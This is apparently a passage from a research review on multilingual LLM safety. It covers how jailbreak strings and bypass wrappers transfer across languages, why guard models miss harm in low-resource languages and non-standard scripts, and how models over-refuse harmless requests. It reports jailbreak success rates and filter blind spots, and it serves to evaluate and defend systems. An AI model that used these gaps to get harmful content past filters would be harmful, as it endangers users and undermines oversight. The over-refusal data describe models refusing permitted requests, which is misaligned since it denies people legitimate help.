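| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% → 47.5% | 4% → 23.5% | 28% → 92% | 38% → 87.5% | 33% → 85.5% |

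The prompt also worked outside English. On GPT-4o, it raised the rate by 11 points in English and 74 in Bengali, and the contrast was similar on a second set of requests. But its effect did not depend on language in any simple way. In Turkish, it had no effect on GPT-4o but raised Sonnet 4's rate by 39 points. Results from one language or model would not have reliably predicted results from the others.

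*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, describes bypasses tested in ten languages as generalising poorly. That fairly describes the scattered results for GPT-4o but not those for Qwen2.5 14B, which gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests in all five languages in the table.

These rates don't show how much the string contributed. The readable rules tell the model not to refuse, and they may account for most of the effect, as the role-play instruction did in the MultiJail test. The rules could also explain the jump in Bengali if GPT-4o's refusals are easier to overcome in that language. Native speakers had checked the judge's labels in every language except Swahili, so the Swahili figures are less certain than the rest.

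### The missing test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the effect of an unchanged machine-found English string alone on requests in another language. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that translation made 74% of a set of English triggers less effective, but a translated trigger is a different sequence of tokens.

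The usual design of multilingual studies partly explains the gap. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that researchers normally translate the entire prompt, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one part. Most safety research is also in English, and someone who studies strings may never try another language. Developers may have run the test privately, or researchers may have withheld results that could help attackers.

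The absence of a study is therefore not evidence that strings fail to transfer, because the published record contains neither failures nor successes. No one can reliably say how often English strings work in other languages or which languages are most exposed. The claim that a string found in English threatens users of every language is an inference from shared refusal mechanisms and from readable prompts. The claim that such strings are harmless outside English rests mainly on failures to transfer between models, but switching models changes more than switching the language of the conversation.

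The sceptical inference is weaker for a string that already works on a given model, because the model stays the same and a change of model is the most common known cause of failure. It is stronger when a string is moved to a different chatbot and a different language at once. The missing experiment would take few resources on open models. Jacobsen's thesis already had the two main things it needs, a set of successful English strings and the same requests in 12 other languages.

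## Why filters trained on English miss harm in other languages

An adversarial string only matters for requests that a filter would otherwise block. If a filter misses half of the harmful requests in some language, ordinary wording gets past it half the time, so adversarial strings are a secondary problem in that language, whether or not they transfer from English.

The argument applies to a chatbot's own refusals, which in many languages separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly than in English. It applies even more directly to guard models, whose only function is to make that separation. Researchers offer four explanations for the weakness. Tests on guard models or similar classifiers support two of them, that there are too few labelled harmful examples and that alarm thresholds are chosen on English data. A third, that words split into more tokens, is still only a hypothesis.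 The fourth, that some harms or slurs have no English counterpart, is plausible but hard to isolate.

### Precision, recall and F1

A guard can fail badly in one language while its overall accuracy stays high. Suppose a guard screens 1,000 requests in each of two languages, and 100 of the requests in each language are harmful.

| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
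| False alarms | 10 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 90% | 91% |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Accuracy is the share of all requests that the guard labels correctly. It falls by only 3.5 points because 900 of the 1,000 requests are harmless and the guard labels nearly all of those correctly. A guard that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, and it barely changes because the guard flags fewer requests of both kinds. The problem shows up clearly in recall, the share of harmful requests that the guard flags.

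Many papers on guards report F1, which combines the two:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 falls in this example, but the score alone can't distinguish missed harmful requests from false alarms. A guard that caught all 100 harmful requests but raised 108 false alarms would also have an F1 of 0.65.

The guard's lower recall in other languages also weakens the whole system. Suppose the guard misses 10% of harmful requests in English and 50% in another language, the chatbot behind it refuses 80% of the harmful requests that reach it in either language, and the two layers fail independently. Then 2% of harmful requests get past both layers in English and 10% in the other language, a fivefold increase even without a bypass string.

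### Few labelled harmful examples

*HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware AI's technical report of July 2026, states that in early tests the company's first guard missed far more harmful requests in translation than in English, but it gives no figure. The company concluded that the guard's training data had included no harmful examples in the other languages.

To catch harm in other languages, the developers first translated only the harmful examples, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. The developers then translated each harmful request together with a harmless one on the same topic, so that every language appeared in both the harmful and harmless examples.

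Balancing the data this way reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them. The table shows results for the smaller of the two released guards, along with the share of harmful examples in its training data for each language group.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Harmful requests missed | False alarms on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 0.3% | 22.1% |
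| European and Hebrew | 26.7% | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The fix seems to have worked for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where false alarms are now about as common as in English. In the Indic and Southeast Asian groups, the guard still flags about two-thirds of harmless requests, and the larger version does only slightly better. The averages in the report match a test set in which Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, so each group's figure probably covers only that one language.

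Astroware AI blames the remaining false alarms partly on the scarcity of harmful examples in these groups. Its own figures don't fit that explanation, since the European and East Asian groups have even smaller shares of harmful examples and far fewer false alarms. The problem isn't inherent to Indic languages either, because *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on data in those languages and reports a mean F1 of about 0.88 across 11 languages.

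The claim that strings are secondary is also weaker for HaloGuard. It already stops more than 90% of plain harmful requests, so adding a string could let many more through.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of training data in decision models, which are language models trained further to give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. In 81 controlled training runs covering many kinds of task, skills learned from English examples carried over to Tamil. A few thousand examples in the target language reduced the largest losses, but the gains tailed off after about 2,000 and never closed the gap.

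The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the underlying language model. Decision models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 were on average 15.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while those built on Google's Gemma 4 lost 4.0 points. One developer had released a model on each base, and the Qwen model lost 15.0 points while the Gemma model lost 3.0. A shortage of labelled examples therefore explains only part of the gap, because a guard's accuracy also depends on how well its base model handles the language.

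Developers can't easily make up the shortage by translating English data. The models that Astroware AI used as translators typically refused to translate 5% to 20% of the harmful requests, and more in low-resource languages. An English keyword check missed one refusal written in Swahili, which entered the data as a harmless example. In a trial with Amharic, a model checking the translations rejected 29 out of 30 that manual review found accurate. Astroware AI turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which are among the languages with the least data.

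Training examples from one low-resource language may partly make up for a lack of examples in others. Aziz and colleagues trained harm classifiers on the internal activity of chatbots and found that adding such examples often improved detection in other low-resource languages. With Gemma, the average F1 was nearly the same on those languages (0.91) as on the language that supplied the examples. With Llama, it was much lower on the other languages (0.63 compared with 0.80).

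### Words split into more tokens

A language model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary that favours high-resource languages. A common English word is usually a single token, while a word in a low-resource language may break into several fragments. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) hypothesises that this splitting weakens safety training, because the model may fail to connect a harmful word with the refusals it learned if the word's meaning is spread over many fragments. The paper notes that nobody has mapped the effect.

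*The Token Tax* (2025) measured general performance rather than safety, so its support is indirect. Across ten models and five subjects, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons, although the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. But languages with little training text also tend to need more tokens per word, so the study cannot separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of scarce training text.

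Token splitting alone cannot explain how chatbots' safety varies by language, because Koyejo and colleagues found that some models were safer in low-resource languages than in English. A convincing test would change how a guard splits words while keeping its training data the same.

### Alarm thresholds set on English

Many guards estimate the probability that a request is harmful and block it if the probability exceeds a threshold set by the operator. A threshold that works in English may not work in other languages. Du and colleagues tested 25 decision models on matched versions of the same questions in English and 13 other languages. For each model, they found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were correct. At the same threshold, an average of 92.6% of accepted answers were correct in the other languages. In Tamil, 90.0% were correct, so the error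 rate among accepted answers was twice as high as in English.

This happened because the models' accuracy fell more than their confidence outside English. On safety tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 points and confidence by only 1.3. The mismatch was greatest on safety tasks in Swahili. These figures include all errors, even false alarms, so they do not measure how much harm a guard would miss.

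Du and colleagues used 500 labelled examples per language to correct the threshold, which brought accuracy on new questions back to 94.9%. But a stricter threshold leaves more questions undecided. The models' confidence met the original threshold on 85% of questions in English, but met the corrected one on only 60% in Tamil. An operator would have to send the rest to a person or a second system, or accept more errors.

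A single threshold can also produce opposite failures in two languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open filters on statements that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. Some were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. Others were harmless but looked like hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. One filter, a toxicity classifier with its threshold at 0.5, typically gave the harmless statements a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It missed 54% of the hateful statements in French and 25% in Portuguese, but raised more false alarms in Portuguese.

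No threshold can help much if the scores barely separate harmful text from harmless text. That was the case in Arabic and Hindi for two more capable guards: PolyGuard, an open guard trained in 17 languages, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard. The Hindi statements used the Latin alphabet, as much informal Hindi online does.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: false alarms | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: false alarms |
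|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi (Latin alphabet) | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Qwen3Guard scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless one 84% of the time in English, and PolyGuard did so 87% of the time. For both guards, the rate was 59% in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, and guessing would give 50%. Lowering the threshold for flagging statements in Arabic and Hindi would mostly have replaced missed hate with false alarms. Native speakers classified the Arabic statements with 86% accuracy and the Hindi ones with 92%, averaged across hateful and harmless statements, so the statements were not especially ambiguous.

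These results call for caution for two reasons. The guards' developers designed them to judge requests to chatbots rather than hate speech. All three researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops its own systems for detecting harm.

### Harms and slurs with no English counterpart

A filter trained on English text, or on translations of it, may have had no training examples of slurs or kinds of abuse that exist only in another culture. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tested two filters on Bengali material built around local harms. The labels from Meta's Llama Guard 4 matched those of the study's judge model no more often than chance would predict, while those from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard matched moderately well.

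Llama Guard seems to have misidentified which cases were harmful, though the test can't show whether unfamiliar local harms were the reason. The paper instead attributes Llama Guard's result to a threshold mismatch, because the guard flagged 15.4% of cases and the judge rated 15.8% as fully harmful. But similar totals can include different cases. If the guard had simply applied a stricter version of the judge's standard, the judge would have rated every flagged case at least partly harmful, and agreement would have been well above chance.

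Researchers build most multilingual safety tests by translating English requests, so these tests contain only harms that someone first expressed in English. A filter could do well on them and still miss every harm specific to another culture.

Translation seems to reduce models' accuracy more on toxic language than on other content. Du and colleagues tested models on RTP-LX, a set of toxic texts available in many languages. On human-translated versions of the same items, the models were 37 points less accurate at judging offensiveness in Swahili than in English, and 20 points less accurate in Thai. On another human-translated test, their accuracy at identifying a text's topic hardly changed. Every RTP-LX item has an English version, so the result is only suggestive about harms that have no English equivalent.

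Filters can also miss harm because of the writing system. Astroware AI told its translators to write Hindi in Devanagari, its standard script, and never in the Latin alphabet. A guard trained on such data would have few examples of the informal Latin spelling that many people use. Sabadin and colleagues found the extreme case in a filter that matched words against a list. Its Hindi entries were in Devanagari, so it missed every hateful statement in the Latin alphabet. It also raised no false alarms, so judged on that figure alone, it would have seemed to treat Hindi speakers best.

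### Comparing guards across test sets

Comparing results from different multilingual tests can suggest a language gap that the evidence doesn't support. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared Ant Group's guard with others on two test sets, PolyGuardPrompts and RTP-LX. PolyGuardPrompts covers 17 languages and consists largely of translated English requests. Qwen3Guard's F1 was 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts and 0.52 on RTP-LX.

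Qwen3Guard labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. Its loose mode counts controversial items as safe, and its strict mode counts them as unsafe. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Bai and colleagues report.

| Mode | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | PolyGuardPrompts | 95% | 75% | 0.84 | 3% |
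| Loose | RTP-LX | 98% | 35% | 0.52 | 3% |
| Strict | PolyGuardPrompts | 89% | 87% | 0.88 | 9% |
| Strict | RTP-LX | 90% | 83% | 0.86 | 29% |

The fall to 0.52 does not measure weakness outside English, because both sets are multilingual and the comparison has no English-only baseline. The sets also test different tasks. PolyGuardPrompts tests whether a guard can recognise requests for harmful help, while many RTP-LX items are insults or other offensive remarks that contain no request. Astroware AI left RTP-LX out of its evaluation for that reason. The published figures also imply that about 43% of the items in PolyGuardPrompts are harmful, compared with 75% in RTP-LX, and a higher harmful share raises precision even if the guard behaves the same way.

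Much of the drop comes from the choice of cutoff. In strict mode, F1 falls only from 0.88 to 0.86. But strict mode also flags 29% of the harmless items in RTP-LX, which isn't apparent from the F1 score. Some other guards did better on RTP-LX than on PolyGuardPrompts, including IBM's Granite Guardian (0.88 versus 0.80).

Translating a single test into several languages gives a fairer comparison. Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) did this for ServiceNow's guard in *AprielGuard*, machine-translating tests of attempted bypasses and plain harmful content into French, Canadian French, German, Japanese, Dutch, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Italian. The guard performed about as well as in English except in Japanese, where its F1 fell slightly. But all of these languages have plenty of training data, so the tests leave out the languages where weakness is most likely.

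The method of translation can change the result too. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by humans and by a large language model. The models did better on the language model's translation in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test, the gap between Tamil and English shrank from 15.3 points to 6.2. Older machine translations that came with published test sets showed no such benefit. Kasundra and colleagues used a specialised translation model, so it is unclear whether their translations made the tests easier or harder.

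### Officially supported languages

The number of languages a developer lists is a poor guide to how well a guard works in each. PolyGuard reports coverage of 17 languages, HaloGuard of 46 and Qwen3Guard of 119. PolyGuard's list includes Arabic and Hindi, the two languages in which it missed the most hate in Sabadin and colleagues' test. HaloGuard's list includes the Indic and Southeast Asian languages in which it raised the most false alarms. Support for a language may mean little more than that the training data contained some translated examples.

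Many operators use hosted services instead of running their own filter. Kasundra and colleagues name the Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety as widely used. A list of the languages a service supports doesn't show how well it works in each one unless the list includes error rates. Sabadin and colleagues advise platforms to ask vendors for those rates by language and dialect. They also warn against treating a lack of flags in a language the filter barely supports as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

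## Evidence that the language gap is uneven and sometimes reversed

If safety filters learn mostly from English, models should be safest in English and less safe in languages with little training text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes studies that consistently find this pattern. In one of them, a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

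In newer tests covering more models, many models are still somewhat safer in English, but for some the gap is close to zero, and a few give more harmful answers in English than in any other language tested.

### Models that were least safe in English

The largest of these tests is by Koyejo and colleagues, who used Deng and colleagues' human-translated MultiJail requests in all ten languages. They tested 16 models from five families, most of them at four settings for how random the answers are, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting answers, about 1.9 million in total.

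English had the highest unsafe-response rate in 22 of the 61 configurations. These reversals were concentrated in certain families.

| Family | Configurations | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 16 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 4 |
| Claude | 5 | 2 |
| GPT | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini | 24 | 0 |

Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so the 22 configurations are not independent evidence. Counting each model once, 6 of 16 were least safe in English.

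The Grok models gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, their safest language. Most of the difference came from versions that answer without reasoning first, whose rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so its reversal is based on far fewer harmful answers. The GPT models mostly followed the expected pattern and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

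A model may seem safe in Javanese only because it didn't understand the request. Koyejo and colleagues checked for this in the Grok family by using another model to detect signs of incomprehension, such as a reply asking for a translation. They found such signs in 2.2% of answers, a figure that matches the combined results for Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Excluding those answers and blocked requests, the unsafe-response rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. Obvious incomprehension therefore explains very little of the reversal. However, the check accepted any answer that engaged with the content, so it would have missed a fluent reply that misunderstood a key word.

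The researchers then tested 53 configurations on a second set of requests, XSafety, whose creators had used Google Translate. As in the first test, 22 were least safe in English. But eight GPT configurations reversed that had not done so before, and the number of Grok configurations that reversed fell by eight. The second test supports the claim that reversals occur, but suggests that they depend on the requests as well as the model family.

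Nobody has explained the reversals. Koyejo and colleagues suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently in training, but they could not examine the models' internals. Most of the models are small, low-cost versions that newer ones have replaced.

### A statistical model of the gap

An unsafe-response rate doesn't show whether the model, the language or the particular request caused a failure. To separate these causes, Koyejo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together. Here the language model takes the test, and a safe answer counts as correct:

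- P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ: the model's general level of safety
- δ: how much safer this model is in this language than in English (negative if it is less safe)
- β: how difficult the request is to handle safely in English
- γ: the difficulty that the language adds to every request for every model
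- τ: the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language
- α: how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. The table shows an invented case in which α = 1, θ = 1 and β = 0.

| Case | Calculation | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | σ(1) | 0.73 |
| Another language, γ = 0.5 | σ(1 − 0.5) | 0.62 |
| Same language, request with τ = 1 | σ(1 − 0.5 − 1) | 0.38 |
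| Same language, τ = 0, model with δ = 1 | σ(1 + 1 − 0.5) | 0.82 |

The last row shows a reversal. The language is still harder in general, but this model's advantage in it outweighs the difficulty. A model is safer outside English whenever δ is greater than γ + τ. Koyejo and colleagues estimated that δ is positive on average for Grok and DeepSeek and negative on average for GPT and Claude.

The apparent size of a gap depends on α. If α were 3 instead of 1, the first three probabilities would be 0.95, 0.82 and 0.18. The same added difficulty can therefore change the results greatly for one request and only slightly for another.

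The data alone cannot fully separate these terms, because adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ leaves all the predictions unchanged. The estimates therefore depend partly on the statistical assumptions. Comparisons between models in the same language avoid this problem because the added amount cancels out. The reversals also persisted when each of the other nine languages replaced English as the reference, with between 19 and 22 configurations still least safe in English.

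The request-specific term τ was large most often in the languages with the least data. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the requests studied were harder in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve physical crimes such as theft rather than abstract topics such as discrimination.

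Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few serious translation errors produced some of the largest gaps. In Bengali, for example, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up. Some answers that the judge model marked as unsafe may have been harmless replies to the mistranslated question. The number of extra tokens in a translated request had almost no relation to τ. This is further evidence against token splitting as the main cause, though any effect on all requests in a language would appear in γ instead.

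Koyejo and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of information predicted whether an answer would be safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the language alone scored 0.53, the model alone scored 0.70, and the specific request in a specific language scored 0.89. In this test, a rule about which languages are safe would have been nearly useless for predicting individual answers.

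### Tests that still favour English

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found the opposite for DeepSeek on the same requests. Human labellers rated every model safest in English. DeepSeek gave harmful answers to 17.4% of requests in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili, while no other model exceeded 10% in any language. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek. The labellers also required a safe answer to be free of misinformation, which could raise the count of harmful answers in languages that a model knows poorly.

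*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 requests in English but to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The paper also reports that Llama reproduced song lyrics on request in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Including such requests would have made the model look safer in Yoruba for a reason unrelated to its safety training.

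Other tests found that English was only slightly safer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human labels, reports that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, though the gap varied by type of harm. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), most models were slightly less safe in Chinese than in English.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared the safety scores of 14 models on English requests and on a four-language set that included English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both, though harder requests might still reveal a gap between languages. The other 12 averaged 0.03 lower on the four-language set, which implies a gap of about 0.04 between English and the other three languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Three models, including two from DeepSeek, scored slightly higher on the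 four-language set.

### The MSafeTemp evaluation

Neuwinger and colleagues tested far more languages, 60 in total. Their test is part of a dataset called MSafeTemp, which also includes training data. They reworded and translated the 200 English requests, and also made harmless versions with similar phrasing to measure over-refusal.

The table shows unsafe-response rates for eight open models, followed by the share of harmless requests that each refused. Apertus is a Swiss model family.

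| Model | Original English | Reworded English | Translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
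| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

The reworded English requests are the fairer comparison, since the translated requests had been reworded in the same way. Olmo's gap is almost unchanged when measured against them. Llama's unsafe-response rate fell from 13.0% on the original English requests to 5.3% on the translated ones, but rewording the requests in English had already lowered it by 5 points. The reversal is therefore about 2.7 points rather than 7.7.

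Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test with 500 other requests in 44 languages. Llama was again less safe in English, at 11.9% compared with 5.6% in the other languages, and Olmo was again safer in English. Gemma had been slightly less safe in English on the first set, but it was safer in English on the second, at 1.6% compared with 3.2% in the other languages.

The direction of a small gap can also depend on which model judges the answers. When the researchers regraded a sample of answers to the second set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.8 points safer outside English with one judge and 4.0 points less safe with another. The original judge's grades had shown almost no difference.

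### The cost in over-refusal

A model that refused everything would have an unsafe-response rate of zero. Llama 3.3's results on the first set show why each language's rate should be reported with a measure of over-refusal.

| Language | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% |
| Spanish | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Estonian | 2.5% | 19.8% |
| English | 8.0% | 0.7% |
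| Korean | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Japanese | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% |

Llama looks safest in Dutch, but it also refused more than a quarter of the harmless Dutch requests in the first set and half of those in the second. In Yoruba and Japanese, it refused almost nothing harmless and gave far more harmful answers. The amount of training text doesn't explain these differences between languages, since Japanese has plenty, yet Llama was much safer in Maltese than in Japanese, at 2.9%.

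Olmo had a similar trade-off but a different ranking of languages. In English it gave harmful answers to 0.2% of harmful requests and refused 11.7% of harmless ones, while in Bengali the figures were 25.1% and 1.5%. In both models, much of the difference between languages could come from how readily the model refuses requests in general, rather than how well it recognises harm. This is similar to the earlier example, where refusal scores shifted relative to a fixed cutoff.

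Grok's reversal could have the same cause. Koyejo and colleagues did not test a separate set of harmless requests, and GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail requests as benign or mostly harmless. A model that refused those 45 in Bengali but answered them in English would seem safer in Bengali without being better at recognising harmful requests.

Models differ in the same way. According to *PowerBench* (2026), the earlier benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. GPT-OSS had a very low unsafe-response rate but refused almost a third of the harmless requests in MSafeTemp. The newer version of the small Apertus model gave far fewer harmful answers than the older one but refused more than twice as many harmless requests. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Qwen3.5 did well on both measures in the first test.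 In the second, however, Qwen3.5 refused 17.0% of harmless requests.

These figures probably overstate over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues asked fluent speakers of 11 languages to check a sample, and the speakers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Some thought a softened or fictional version was still harmful, so refusing such a request may not be a mistake.

*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, separately counts off-target or incoherent replies, which are neither refusals nor useful answers. Models often refused close to half of its harmless requests, and off-target replies were more common in African languages than in English. For harmful requests, the combined rate of harmful answers and off-target replies was higher in lower-resource languages, though neither rate alone showed a clear pattern by language resources.

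Researchers know less about over-refusal in low-resource languages. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced a test of 8,400 harmless requests that look alarming, but it covers only seven languages, none of them low-resource.

### Requests inside bypass wrappers

Neuwinger and colleagues also placed requests inside wrappers, which are prewritten passages of readable text meant to make a model comply. They used 300 harmful requests in each of 58 languages and wrapped harmless requests the same way.

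| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | under 0.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.3% | 26.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Apertus 70B | 30.9% | 6.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 31.8% | 5.3% |

Qwen resisted the wrappers almost completely, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests inside them. These refusals may be easier to defend than ordinary over-refusal, because the wrapper itself looks like an attempted bypass. The Apertus models rarely refused harmless requests but gave by far the most harmful answers.

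The researchers measured the effect of the wrappers themselves by testing four smaller models on the same requests with and without a wrapper. On average, a wrapper raised the unsafe-response rate of Apertus 8B by 18.0 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B by 11.2 points. It made no clear difference to Olmo 3 7B or Qwen3.5 9B. *Beyond Binary Labels* also found that common bypass templates barely affected two Qwen models, and that MiniMax-M3 gave fewer harmful answers with them than without.

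These results provide little evidence about whether bypasses transfer from English. The wrappers were translated, and the main test of wrapped harmful requests did not include English. The results do show that even a readable bypass may have a large effect on one model and none on another.

### Consequences for the other explanations

Reversals are compatible with a model using one refusal mechanism in every language. Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions in languages where the same model's behaviour differed greatly. But reversals do show that refusals are not always strongest in English. If a string weakened refusals by the same amount in every language, it might be just strong enough to work in English on a model like Grok and still fail in Bengali, where the model is more inclined to refuse.

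Koyejo and colleagues also found that models that refuse one type of harm generally refuse others, which they interpret as a sign of a shared mechanism. This is weaker evidence for transfer than the experiments that altered models directly, because it concerns types of harm rather than languages, and because separate mechanisms that improve together with better training could also produce the pattern.

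None of these tests used machine-found strings, so they mostly don't affect the case against transfer, which is that such strings depend on exact tokens and a particular model. But the reversals make a failed transfer harder to interpret. If an English string fails in Dutch, the string may depend on its English context, or the model may refuse more in Dutch. Llama's results suggest the second possibility is realistic.

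The uneven language gap most weakens the claim that bypass strings hardly matter because filters are already weak outside English. That claim fits Olmo in Bengali, where the model answers a quarter of harmful requests without any bypass. It doesn't fit Llama in Dutch or Grok in Bengali, where plain harmful requests succeed less often than in English and a bypass would have more room to raise the success rate.

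When Neuwinger and colleagues worked local groups, events and institutions into the requests, five of seven models gave fewer harmful answers on the first set. But in a smaller comparison on two models, fewer than half of the requests that got harmful answers did so in both their local and generic versions. A filter may therefore miss particular local harms even if local content doesn't raise the average rate of harmful answers.

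Most of this evidence concerns the models' own refusals, so it does not contradict the finding that several guard models missed far more harmful content in some languages than in English. A chatbot whose model refuses more reliably in Hindi than in English could still be less safe in Hindi overall if its guard model catches much less harmful content there.

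## How to tell transfer from other causes of failure

A high unsafe-response rate in another language doesn't by itself show that an English adversarial string works there. The filter may already have been weak in that language, or the translation may have changed the meaning of the requests. The model may have produced gibberish, and the judge model may have graded the answers wrongly. In a small test, the result may also be due to chance.

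### A worked comparison

Suppose researchers send a chatbot 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in another language, first without an English bypass string and then with it. The results below are invented.

| | English | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers without the string | 2 | 20 |
| Unsafe answers with the string | 12 | 24 |
| Effect of the string | 10 points | 4 points |
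| Standard error of the effect | 3.5 points | 5.9 points |

With the string, the chatbot gives twice as many unsafe answers in the other language as in English, but the string raises the rate of unsafe answers by only 4 percentage points there, compared with 10 in English.

Even the 4 points may be chance. The standard error is the typical amount by which a result would vary if researchers repeated the test with new requests of the same kind. For the difference between two rates, p and q, each measured on n requests, it is:

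- standard error = √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ n]

In the other language, this gives √[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 100], or 5.9 points. The string's effect is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be zero. But the range within two standard errors of that effect runs from about −8 to 16 points, which includes effects larger than the one in English, so the test doesn't show that the string fails to transfer either.

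The result also doesn't show that the string works less well in the other language. The string's effects in the two languages differ by 6 points, with a standard error of about 7. Researchers would need about 520 requests per condition, instead of 100, for a 6-point difference to equal two standard errors. Even then, they would miss a true difference of that size about half the time.

These calculations treat the four sets of answers as independent. Because the requests are the same each time, researchers can learn more by counting the requests whose answers changed. The clearest possible result in the other language would be four answers that changed from safe to unsafe and none that changed from unsafe to safe. This would still be weak evidence, because if changes in both directions were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight.

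*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* shows the same difficulty in real data. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and between five and eight in each of the other five languages. If five unsafe answers were divided at random between two languages, all five would fall in the same language about 6% of the time. The evidence for any single language is therefore modest, although the combined total is harder to attribute to chance. The paper's intervals for English extend to 7.1% on one group of requests and 13.3% on the other, so the true English rate may not be zero.

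Models can also change their answers when the request stays the same. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often guard models changed their verdicts through noise alone, a rate the paper calls the placebo floor. Rewording the English requests changed at most 1.4% more verdicts than this for any guard. Without the placebo floor, some of the noise would have looked like an effect of the wording.

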